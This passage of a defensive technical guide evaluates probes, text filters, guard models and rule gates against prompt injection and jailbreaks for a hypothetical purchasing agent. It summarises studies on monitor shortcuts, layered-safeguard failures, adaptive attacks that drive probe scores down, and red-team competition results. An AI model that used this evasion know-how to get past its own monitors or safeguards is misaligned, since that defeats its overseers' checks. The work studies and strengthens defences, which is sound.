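### What false alarms cost

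When a probe sends what it flags to a slower second check, each false alarm triggers an unnecessary check. Kale and Vishwanath cite the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 as evidence that Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

Suppose an agent reads a million tool outputs, of which 1% carry an attack. That makes 10,000 attacked outputs and 990,000 harmless ones, so

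second checks = 10,000 × share of attacks flagged + 990,000 × false alarm rate

At the default threshold in familiar applications, the probe with matched data flags about 6.5% of ordinary tool outputs, which is about 64,000 false alarms. It also flags nearly all of the attacks, so 74,000 outputs need a second check. At one second per check, that takes about 21 hours. The standard probe flags just under 31% of ordinary outputs, which raises the number of second checks to 315,000 and the time to about 88 hours.

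At a 1% attack rate, only about one in seven second checks would involve a real attack, even with the better probe. Estimated attack rates for web pages are lower than 1%, which would make that share even smaller.

Whether the saving matters depends on the volume and on who does the checking. If the purchasing assistant reads 5,000 passages a day, the standard probe would send about 1,575 of them for a second check, and the better one would send 370. A language model that takes one second per check would need about 26 minutes for each day's passages with the standard probe and 6 minutes with the better one. A person who takes a minute per check would need about 26 hours with the standard probe and just over 6 hours with the better one.

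### The threshold can reverse the ranking

Besides the default threshold, Kale and Vishwanath tried one that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications and one that flags 1% of normal outputs in the application where the probe will run. Setting either requires ordinary traffic but no examples of attacks. Each cell in the next table gives the share of successful attacks (those the agent obeyed) that the probe flags, followed by the number of second checks per million outputs. All figures are medians over the six models.

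| Threshold | Applications | Standard probe | Probe with matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Familiar | 100%, 315,000 | 99%, 74,000 |
| Default | New | 100%, 290,000 | 88%, 41,000 |
| From the training applications | Familiar | 79%, 20,000 | 95%, 21,000 |
| From the training applications | New | 80%, 60,000 | 82%, 37,000 |
| From the application's own traffic | Familiar | 86%, 18,000 | 94%, 31,000 |
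| From the application's own traffic | New | 87%, 23,000 | 74%, 21,000 |

When the threshold is set on the training applications, the probe with matched data catches more attacks in familiar applications for about the same number of checks. Most of that gain comes from the change in fitting, since the refitted probe without the new data already catches 91%. In new applications, the two probes catch about as many attacks as each other. Across individual models, the probe with matched data was clearly ahead on two and clearly behind on two.

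With a threshold set on the new application's own traffic, the standard probe catches more attacks, 87% against 74%, at a similar false-alarm rate. Most clean twins score below this strict threshold, so the shortcut causes few false alarms, and most successful attacks still score above it. The purchasing office could therefore get much of the benefit by recording a few weeks of its own traffic and moving the threshold, without retraining anything.

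That advice depends on what the traffic contains. AgentDojo's tool outputs include few requests to human readers, while a real inbox contains many. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many second checks would be needed if a quarter of normal outputs contained a harmless instruction. In a new application, with the threshold set from its own traffic, the standard probe would need 54,000 checks per million and the probe with matched data would need 33,000. In familiar applications, the standard probe would need fewer, at 34,000 compared with 71,000 for the probe with matched data. These figures are projections from the test cases, not measurements of real mail.

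### A filter that reads only the words

Kale and Vishwanath also trained a text filter on the latest tool output. It counts words and pairs of words, giving more weight to rare ones, and has no access to hidden states or the position in the conversation. It still learned the formatting shortcut. It flagged 81% of look-alikes in familiar applications with the standard data and 4% with the matched data.

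In familiar applications, the text filter with matched data did better than the probe on most measures. It flagged 8% of clean twins and 11% of harmless instructions, while the probe flagged 17% and 33%. With the threshold from the training applications, the filter caught a median of 100% of successful attacks. But it flagged 85% of plain-text attacks, fewer than the probe's 96%. AgentDojo's formatted attacks repeat the same phrases, which probably favours a filter that counts words.

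The filter's threshold doesn't carry over to new applications. The filter caught only 38% of successful attacks there when it used the threshold from the training applications, compared with 82% for the probe. It caught 87% when the threshold was set from the new application's own traffic, more than the probe's 74%. An office that can record its own traffic may therefore not need a probe for attacks like these. The study didn't compare the probes with trained text detectors such as Meta's Prompt Guard.

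### A banner on a screenshot

Agents that read screenshots have a similar problem. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) replayed 80 recorded website tasks from the Mind2Web collection to the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At one step of each task, they painted a banner with a malicious instruction onto the screenshot. A probe on the model's hidden states separated these screenshots from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

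They then kept the banner's position, size, font and colour but changed its content, and scored the new screenshots with the same probe.

| Banner | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured box without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

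The probe scored gibberish about the same as a malicious instruction, so most of the 0.998 must come from detecting banner text in a certain style. The probe may also respond somewhat to meaning, because the malicious banner scored higher than the harmless instruction in 18 of 20 pairs. However, the harmless banners used only five different sentences.

Li and colleagues also planted instructions in the page's underlying text and in tool replies, where the probes had AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.771. A baseline of four numbers scored 1.000 on both, because one of the numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version, which is zero for every clean step. The baseline's score shows that the test was weak, but the baseline couldn't serve as a defence because a working monitor has no clean version to compare with. When they planted harmless text of similar length instead, the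 probes tended to score it higher than the attacks.

The study covers one model, and only 20 of its tasks were in the test set. The 95% confidence interval for the comparison with scrambled characters runs from 0.327 to 0.647, so a moderate difference in either direction is possible. A small run on a 32-billion-parameter model also produced a high score, but it didn't include the altered banners, so it can't show whether the larger model has the same weakness. The replay always continued with the recorded correct action, so the study didn't measure whether the agent would have obeyed.

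### Whether more data solves the problem

Dong and colleagues replied to Li and colleagues' study by training probes on larger and larger datasets. As the datasets grew, the gap between AUROC on the training data and AUROC on their strictest test narrowed. They took this as a sign that the probes relied less on shortcuts. A probe trained on AgentDojo also reached an AUROC of 0.965 on examples from two other benchmarks.

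A narrowing gap can only reveal shortcuts that work in training but fail in the test, so it can't reveal reliance on position or length, which work in both. Kale and Vishwanath's standard probes still flagged most clean twins despite having roughly 17,000 to 24,000 training examples, about as many as Dong and colleagues used. The fall in attack success when Dong and colleagues' probe triggered a warning to the agent still stands, because they counted obeyed attacks and completed tasks directly.

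Dong and colleagues also tried to identify what their probes respond to. They wrote 128 possible explanations, such as "a tool output contains a directive about how I should respond", and measured how strongly the model agreed with each one on thousands of examples. An explanation's score is

√(a × g)

where a is the strength of the rank correlation between the model's agreement and the probe's score, and g is 2 × (AUROC − 0.5), using the model's agreement alone to detect injections. With a = 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.9, g is 0.8 and the score is 0.63. The explanation about a directive came first for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-27B. The plain statement that there is a risk of prompt injection never came first and ranked as low as 87th. These are correlations, and the method can't find a shortcut that nobody put on the list. Comparing an attack with its clean twin doesn't require anyone to guess the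 shortcut in advance.

Leaving out a whole source of data is a harder test than leaving out some of its examples. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test examples came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was held out of training. The drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models. Fomin found many features that depended on particular datasets, but David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, note that these features did not turn out to cause the drop.

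### Accepting or rejecting a probe

A probe should be tested on outputs from the agent's own tools. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen text detectors on harmless tool outputs, produced by running the correct tool calls from two benchmarks without any attack. False alarm rates ranged from zero to over 90%. One detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs. Another caught 95.1% of injections on the BIPIA benchmark but 2.1% on AgentDojo, with the threshold set to a 1% false alarm rate each time. These detectors read text, but the same caution seems sensible for probes.

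For the purchasing assistant, the procedure could run as follows.

1. Record the assistant doing its ordinary work with no attack. Then repeat the same tasks with test injections in the calendar, emails and web pages. Keep some tasks and at least one whole application out of training.
2. Train a baseline on position and length, using the same split. If its AUROC is close to the probe's, ignore that AUROC and judge the probe by the remaining steps.
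3. Score every test attack against its clean twin, a look-alike, a harmless instruction and a plain-text version. Use several formats, and sentences that don't appear in the training data. For screenshots, add banners with scrambled text and with no text.
4. Set the threshold on ordinary traffic from half of the tasks and measure false alarms on the other half. A few dozen outputs are too few to measure a rate of about 1%.
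5. Convert the false alarm rate into second checks per day. An office that reads 5,000 passages and can afford 100 second checks needs a combined rate of at most 2%, including real attacks and the usual number of emails containing requests.
6. Train a text filter on the same examples and compare it with the probe at the same number of second checks, counting the attacks that the agent actually obeyed.

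The office should reject the probe if it exceeds the budget, if it flags look-alikes about as often as attacks at the chosen threshold, or if the text filter catches as many attacks within the same budget. If the probe passes in familiar applications but fails in the one left out, the office can use it where it has been trained but should collect new examples before using it elsewhere. If the model changes, the office will need to train and test a new probe, because the hidden states will be different. These steps do not cover an attacker who knows about the probe.

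## Combining the checks

Even a probe that passes all these tests will miss some attacks, so the purchasing assistant needs other checks. A second check helps only to the extent that it catches attacks the first one misses. If a text filter and a probe have both learned to recognise one style of formatted message, both may miss the same plainly worded request.

### The joint miss rate

Suppose a text filter misses 20% of attacks, a probe misses 10%, and the assistant rejects a passage if either check flags it. An attack then gets through only if both miss it. If the misses are unrelated, the probe also misses 10% of the attacks that got past the filter, so 2% of all attacks get through (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02).

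In practice, some attacks are hard for every check, so misses tend to coincide. To measure this, score each check 1 when it misses an attack and 0 when it catches one. For a check with miss rate p, the scores have a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The product of the two checks' scores is 1 only when both miss, so the mean of the product is the joint miss rate. The correlation ρ is the mean of the product minus the product of the means, divided by both standard deviations:

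ρ = (joint miss rate − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Rearranging this gives

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the filter misses 20% of attacks and the probe misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, both checks miss 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of attacks. If the misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 8%, four times as high. The probe alone would let through 100 of 1,000 attacks. Adding the filter would stop 80 of those if the misses are unrelated, but only 20 at ρ = 0.5.

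A correlation of 0.5 is also closer to complete overlap than it sounds. The joint miss rate can't exceed the probe's own miss rate of 0.1, so ρ can't exceed (0.1 − 0.02) / 0.12 = 0.67 here. At that value, the filter catches nothing that the probe misses.

False alarms accumulate, because either check can raise one:

joint false alarm rate = f₁ + f₂ − share of harmless inputs that both flag

If the filter flags 2% of harmless passages and the probe 3%, together they flag 4.94% when their false alarms are unrelated and 3% when they overlap completely. Seven checks with unrelated false alarms at 2% each would flag 13% of harmless passages. Checks therefore work best together when they flag the same harmless passages but miss different harmful ones.

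Multiplying miss rates also assumes that each check inspects the input that carries the attack. The textbook by Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, illustrates this with invented rates. A model's own training, an input filter and an output filter miss 40%, 30% and 50% of direct attacks by a user, so 6% get past all three. When the instructions are hidden in retrieved documents, 42% get past the model and the output filter, and the input filter barely helps because it never reads the documents. In the example, the rate falls to 4.2% only when a separate model without tools reads the documents and passes on a structured summary.

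### In parallel or in sequence

When checks run in parallel, the assistant waits only for the slowest one but runs all of them on every passage. When they run in sequence, it can stop at the first one that flags the passage. If any flag leads to rejection, both arrangements reach the same decisions. The sequence saves little computation, though, because most passages are harmless and have to go through every check.

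A cascade saves much more because it stops when the first check finds nothing. Only flagged passages go to a second check, which makes the decision. If the checks cost c₁ and c₂ per passage and the first sends on a share e, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂

The drawback is a higher miss rate, because either check can let an attack through. If the two checks' errors are independent, a cascade with the miss rates above would miss 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 28% of attacks. False alarms would fall to 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06%, since both checks have to flag a harmless passage before the system rejects it. Because false alarms are so rare, designers set the first check to flag generously, so that it misses few attacks, and rely on the second to clear the harmless passages.

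The order of the checks also matters when one check changes the input to the next. For example, a text cleaner changes the hidden states, so a probe needs separate thresholds for cleaned and uncleaned passages.

### A probe in front of a larger classifier

Anthropic developed a cascade to stop its Claude models from helping users make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes how the cascade evolved through four versions.

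The first version had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for Claude's answer. Attackers could get past both with material that looked harmful only when someone read the prompt and answer together. The second version therefore used a single classifier that checks the answer in the context of the prompt, which takes 1.5 times as much compute.

In the third version, a smaller classifier reads all the traffic and sends about 10% of it to a larger one. The smaller classifier costs about a third as much to run, so the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the larger one on all traffic. The smaller classifier accounts for about 77% of that average cost, which made it the obvious part to replace.

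The fourth version replaces it with a linear probe on Claude's hidden states. In one example, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier and adds almost no compute itself, so the average compute is about 5.5% of what running that classifier on all traffic would take. That is roughly an eighth of the compute the third version uses.

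The probe scores each token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. The training program therefore averages the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens and weights each position in proportion to e^score. If two positions score 2 and −2, they get 98% and 2% of the weight. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange then has little effect on training, while a high score in a harmless exchange brings a large penalty. The probe reads all network layers at once, and versions that read fewer did worse.

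The larger classifier doesn't overrule the probe. The system combines their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the threshold is 0 and the probe gives an exchange a score of 2. If the classifier gives it −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and Claude's answer goes through. If the classifier gives it −1, the final score is 0.65, and the system refuses, even though the classifier alone would have allowed the answer.

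The next table compares the four versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attackers' queries | Production traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
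| One classifier for both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Smaller classifier, then larger | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

The saving in compute is large and easy to measure. The refusal rate of 0.05% is low, but it isn't the lowest. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with 0.38% for an earlier published system, but their own version of that design had a rate of only 0.073%, and the third version had a rate of 0.036%.

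They also call the fourth version the most robust, based on very few events. At the third version's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. The result is good evidence that the cheaper fourth version isn't much weaker than the third, but not that it is stronger. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the fourth version, and none found a method that worked on all eight questions at that level of detail.

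### Do probes and classifiers miss different attacks?

Cunningham and colleagues compared how different detectors ranked the same attacks, using about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work had not gone into the training data. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two detectors put the attacks in the same order. The correlation was lower between the probe and an external classifier than between two external classifiers, so the probe seems to respond to different signals. Averaging the scores of the probe and the small classifier also stopped more attacks than either did alone, and the improvement was larger than the one from combining two external classifiers.

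This is plausible, since both external classifiers are language models that process the text, while the probe uses the state of the model writing the answer. But the rank correlation isn't the ρ in the joint-failure formula, which concerns misses at a particular threshold. The researchers also chose the best mixture for each pair on the test data, which somewhat inflates every pair's results. Equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the small classifier, so this probably matters little. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, which is a more practical concern.

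### Seven safeguards against an attacker who knows them

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed reported much less favourable results. They used seven safeguards to protect two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, from users making 100 kinds of harmful request. Both models date from 2023 and have 7 billion parameters, so they are old and small by current standards.

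Two of the checks were text filters, one for improbable wording and one for unusual tokens. Two were linear probes, one on an early network layer and one on a middle layer. Another was a guard model with 8 billion parameters that classified prompts and answers. The remaining two changed how the protected model answered. One was a system prompt that encouraged refusal, and the other ran the model on several randomly altered copies of the prompt and returned an answer from the majority.

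An automated search, designed with full knowledge of how each check worked, then looked for prompts that would get past it. Without any defence, the search succeeded on 74% of the requests to Vicuna. The guard model reduced this to 3% and the vote over altered copies to 65%. With each of the other five checks, the rate was between 72% and 75%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse. In terms of the purchasing assistant, where an attacker wants the price list, they are:

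- **Shared vulnerability of a goal.** The attacker finds one message that gets the price list past the text filter and another that gets it past the probe.
- **Joint failure on an input.** One and the same message gets past both checks. The formula applies to this quantity.
- **Breach rate of the whole system.** The attacker works against all the checks at once, as a real attacker would.

If the filter stops every known message that gets past the probe, the two checks together stop all known attacks. They can still share a vulnerability, and an attacker who targets both might find a new message that gets past both.

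The shared-vulnerability correlations between the six checks other than the guard model ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, but this is not strong evidence of common weaknesses. As a control, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly on Vicuna with no defence. Those runs had an average correlation of 0.620, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. No pair of checks exceeded this average by more than 0.026, and the control correlation itself varied by 0.094 from one pair of runs to another.

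The checks aren't independent, but the experiment can't show that they fail on the same requests because they are similar. When the researchers adjusted for how easily each request succeeded without a defence, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

Measuring how often checks fail on the same input also requires a control. The filter for improbable text and the early-layer probe failed together on all 800 shared prompts, a correlation of 1. Because neither blocked any prompts, this correlation is not evidence of how they work. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend scoring the undefended model on the same prompts, which shows when a check has no effect.

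### The assembled system

The guard model dominated the results on Vicuna, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked a stack of the other six checks. The attacker succeeded on 57.3% of requests, compared with 64.7% against the strongest of the six alone. They had predicted 47.3% from the individual tests, because the attacker had beaten all six checks separately on that share of requests. The stack therefore lowered the success rate by 7.4 percentage points, less than half the predicted 17.4.

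They attribute the gap to interactions between the checks. Chance in the search probably explains part of it as well. Two attack runs on the undefended model, each with a success rate of 0.74 and a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

of requests. A prediction made in this way for two checks that do nothing would be 67%, although the true breach rate is 74%. Alotaibi and Ahmed found gaps of about this size, 7 to 9 points, for the four pairs of checks they attacked together. Requiring success in six separate runs lowers the prediction further.

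In both cases, the results for individual checks overstated how well the combination worked. The pairs did no better than the stronger check in each pair. On Llama-2, the attacker beat the six-check stack on 6.3% of requests. The predicted rate was 1.3%, and the rate for the best single check was 5.3%.

Interactions between checks are much clearer in the false refusals. On Vicuna, the full seven-check stack refused 83% of harmless prompts. Without interactions, the expected rate was 60%, the share of prompts refused under at least one check when each was tested alone. Measuring false refusals involves no attack search, so chance in the attack can't explain the difference. Of the 100 prompts, the stack refused 23 that the model had answered under every individual check. The likely cause is the two checks that change how the model answers, which together can produce refusals that neither produces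 alone.

These harmless prompts were deliberately difficult because the benchmark pairs them with harmful ones on similar subjects, so the 83% is not comparable with the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured on ordinary traffic. The result does show how poorly a threshold can transfer to different prompts. The researchers had set the probes to flag about 1% of general instructions, but the middle-layer probe flagged 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts.

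### What happened to the middle-layer probe

On unaltered prompts, the middle-layer probe separated harmful from harmless requests to Vicuna with an AUROC of 0.93 and blocked 89 of 100 harmful ones. It blocked none of the 300 prompts that the search had optimised. The search lowered the probe's scores by 66.4 points on average.

On Llama-2, the reported block rate on optimised prompts was 49%, but this overstates how much the probe protected the model. In a closer analysis, Alotaibi and Ahmed count 48 requests for which the search ran out of time before finding a prompt that would get past the probe. The probe blocked none of the 52 evading prompts the search found. It may have made the search harder, but it protected very little, because without a defence the attacker had succeeded on only one of those 48 requests.

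A high block rate can mislead when the prompts come from attacks on other checks. The probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts on Llama-2, but the attacker still succeeded almost as often as with no defence, because nearly all the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

The guard model's result also depended on the attacker. Attacks got past it 3% of the time when the automated search rewrote the requests and 19% of the time when a language model did, although the language model tried only a thirtieth as many prompts. Every other check did better against the language model than against the search. A designer who tested only with the search would have thought the guard model almost sufficient.

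### Why both results can hold

Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe complements a larger classifier, while Alotaibi and Ahmed found that an attacker could make a probe useless. These findings don't conflict, because the studies measured different things and tested different attacks.

The evidence that probes and classifiers miss different attacks comes from a fixed set of attacks that nobody had optimised against the probe being tested. Alotaibi and Ahmed's search, by contrast, could test every candidate against the probe's threshold and keep the ones that passed. A probe can respond to different signals than a text classifier does and still be easy to evade for someone who can query it freely. The human attackers who tested Anthropic's full system did adapt to it, but only through the ordinary interface to the defended model.

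Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes checked only the user's prompt, so disguising the request was enough to evade them. Anthropic's probe also checks the answer as Claude writes it, so an attacker has to get harmful content out of the model without raising the score at any point.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also did not test the comparison that Cunningham and colleagues made. Their only external classifier, the guard model, blocked nearly everything in the main attack. Its correlations with the probes were about 0.06, but it had too few misses to compare with theirs.

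Neither study used injected instructions, so neither provides a miss rate for the purchasing assistant. The most useful lesson for the assistant's owner is probably to hide probe scores from outsiders, because an attacker who can read the score after every attempt has far more information for improving the next one than an attacker who learns only that an email went unanswered.

### Rules beside language models

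A gate at the end of the chain can also check the action the agent proposes. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (October 2026) tested such gates on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a gate should block. One gate was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and four were language models acting as judges. No attacker adapted to the gates during the study.

The fixed rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.4% of the time, and the observed rate was 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1% of the actions if their misses were independent, but they both missed 5.2%, which corresponds to ρ = 0.43 in the joint-failure formula.

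Yang converts such results into a number of independent checks:

equivalent checks = log(joint miss rate) / log(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two judges, this is log(0.052) / log(0.105) = 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of what an independent check would. The rules and the judge come to 2.1. Judges from different companies were no real improvement. A DeepSeek model paired with each of the four original judges gave between 1.3 and 1.4.

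Accuracy alone was a poor guide to which gate to add. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule gate's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting cases referred to a person as misses, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. The original rules caught far more of the judges' misses than a fourth judge did.

One judge often referred cases to a person instead of deciding. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't, and this choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions. An office should count referrals as catches only if someone reviews them.

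Yang found no correlation between the rules' misses and the judges', but he stresses that he didn't establish independence, and his planned statistical tests for it failed. On another team's collection of risky code, where every gate missed most cases, the rules and judges were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. The rules also missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a field they didn't cover, and an attacker who knows their patterns can avoid them.

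The purchasing assistant can use rules that are harder to evade than text patterns. The rule "Pay only accounts already on file" checks the receiving account, so rewording an email doesn't get around it. The rule still applies if the filter, probe and judge all fail to recognise the email as an attack.

### Ordering the checks and setting thresholds together

For the purchasing assistant, the checks that take the least compute and need no language model should come first: signatures, file formats and permitted fields. Text and image cleaners then process the sources that need them. The probe scores every passage as the agent reads it, and a second model, which sees the buyer's request but has no tools, examines the passages that the probe flags. Finally, fixed rules check every payment or outgoing message, including those based on passages that were not flagged. This last step is essential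 because nothing else can catch an attack once the probe has missed it.

The owner has to set the thresholds together, because the best setting for the second check depends on which passages the probe sends it. Suppose the office reads 5,000 harmless passages a day and can tolerate 20 false alarms. The table shows three possible settings, with invented rates.

| Probe sends on | Second check then blocks | Harmless passages checked twice per day | False alarms per day | Attacks missed (%) |
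|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% of harmless passages, 97% of attacks | 5% of harmless passages, 95% of attacks | 400 | 20 | 7.9 |
| 2% of harmless passages, 85% of attacks | 5% of harmless passages, 95% of attacks | 100 | 5 | 19.3 |
| 2% of harmless passages, 85% of attacks | 20% of harmless passages, 98% of attacks | 100 | 20 | 16.7 |

The first and third settings produce the same number of false alarms, but the first misses less than half as many attacks. Making the second check stricter in the third setting can't make up for the 15% of attacks that never reach it. The first setting runs the second check 300 more times a day.

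To find such settings, the owner should record both scores for every test passage, including those the probe would have let through. A program can then try many pairs of thresholds, discard those that exceed the limits on false alarms or second checks, and keep the pair that misses the fewest attacks. With both scores recorded, the owner can also count the joint misses directly instead of making an assumption about ρ. The same records can be used to compare blending the two scores, as Anthropic does, with basing the final decision on the second score alone.

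If a new check can reject passages on its own, its false alarms count towards the same limit of 20. The owner can make room for it by adjusting the existing thresholds so that they raise fewer false alarms, then count how many attacks the whole set misses. If that number doesn't fall, the new check isn't worth adding, however accurate it is alone.

The chosen thresholds apply only to the exact models used in the test. When Yang requested one version of Claude Opus, the service answered 50 of 112 batches with another, and in 36 of those batches the change was visible only in the log of each call. The owner should log the model version each time the second check runs and repeat the threshold search when the version changes.

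## Testing the whole defence and counting its cost

The purchasing assistant's thresholds are based on recorded passages, but an attacker can write new passages. To test the finished system, its owner needs people or programs that study the defences and try to get past them. The test also has to include ordinary purchasing work, because an assistant that refused everything would stop every attack but be useless.

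### Before the attacks

The owner should start with the list of who can write to each entry point, and add what those people can see and might want. A pump seller, for example, wants the order but can't read the buyer's request. Each combination of entry point and goal is a scenario to test, such as a seller using a product photo to win an order.

Test results depend heavily on what the attacker knows. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at Google DeepMind in which the attacker knew neither the earlier conversation nor the private data they were trying to steal, so one planted text had to work across many conversations. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which participants read the whole conversation before writing an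 attack and knew exactly which action would count as success.

Each entry point needs its own test result. In the competition, 8.9% of attack attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded when it called tools, and 16.2% succeeded when it worked from screenshots. A text-only test would have missed the higher rate.

The owner then runs the same legitimate tasks with and without the defences, before anyone attacks. These tasks should differ from those used to set the thresholds.

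### Why old attacks make a defence look better

Many papers test a defence on a fixed set of attacks written before the defence existed. Suppose a defence stops 99 of 100 such attacks, which gives an attack success rate of 1%. A real attacker would look for the one that works and send it every time, or rewrite one that nearly worked. The developers may also have tuned the defence on similar attacks, and the test attacks may be weak, as in some benchmarks for text cleaners.

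*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks, using adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The defences relied on extra instructions in the prompt, training on known attacks, separate detectors, or tests whose details the attacker wasn't supposed to know. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

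One of the 12 was Meta-SecAlign, the training method used on the receiving model in the KV cache study. Its reported attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the rate rose to 96% under an adaptive search.

These figures show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is little evidence that a defence would stop a determined attacker. They don't predict how often an outsider would beat the purchasing assistant, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker a lot of computing power. Against the detectors, the search also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider wouldn't see. Nor can the rates be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used different benchmarks for different defences.

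Results on old attacks also depend on which model the attacks were collected from, because a strong model can get a perfect score on attacks collected from a weak one. Dziemian and colleagues took successful attacks from their competition and tried them on other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model.

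Google's tests of Gemini 2.5, which had extra training to resist injections, show how misleading it can be to test a defence only with existing attacks. Shi and colleagues first used 1,799 prompts with planted texts that they had prepared against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. The researchers then searched for new attacks on Gemini 2.5. In one scenario, where text planted in a calendar entry had to extract a passport number, the best one worked in 94.6% of conversations. The 18% comes from a different mix of scenarios, so the new attacks don't explain the whole gap. But the researchers say that without them, they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

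### Attacking the assembled system

The testers should attack the complete assistant with every check switched on, and they should have full documentation of how the checks work. Testing the parts separately isn't enough, because the study of seven safeguards found that separate tests overstated how well the safeguards worked together. The testers need the documentation because an attacker who knows about a defence can make it nearly useless, as happened with JPEG compression of shop pages.

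Testing a defence with one method of attack isn't enough. In the calendar scenario, Shi and colleagues ran three automated searches against Gemini 2.5, and the best texts from each worked in 94.6%, 59.6% and 0% of conversations. An office that used only the last search would have recorded no successful attacks.

Old attacks also remain useful for testing. The same researchers tested eight defences for Gemini 2.0 against three searches each. In 8 of the 24 cases, texts prepared against the undefended model worked better than texts prepared against the defended one. This is probably because some defences give a search poor feedback without making the model much safer, so the search performs poorly even though an existing attack still works.

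Human testers find attacks that automated search misses. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search used by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, while people succeeded in every case. The human result combines the efforts of more than 500 competition participants. An office with two or three testers can partly make up for having fewer people by giving them the design documents and plenty of time.

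None of these three studies let the attacker supply vectors directly, so the purchasing office has to design its own tests for the catalogue feed and the logistics agent's cache, in which someone alters the vectors the way a dishonest supplier could. These tests should include a validly signed cache that a compromised sender computed from a malicious page.

Testing the combination can also show that it works better than its parts. In Google's calendar scenario, the strongest search succeeded 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 alone. Its success rate was 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 with an added warning not to reveal private information, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with the same warning. The warning evidently accounted for most of the reduction. Shi and colleagues suspect that it suits their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one extra tool call, and may do worse against longer attacks.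 The warning could also stop the assistant from sharing private data when the user wants it to.

### What an attack success rate counts

The competition's results can look different depending on which figures are reported. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the models date from 2025, so these rates don't show how current models compare.

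Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants beat it at least once in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios (35%). An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If each try had an independent 0.5% chance, 200 tries would give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). In the competition, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts.

The high rates in the other two studies measure different things. Nasr and colleagues measured how often a long search produced a working attack, and Shi and colleagues measured how many conversations one prepared text worked in. The owner should therefore report at least the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which any attempt did.

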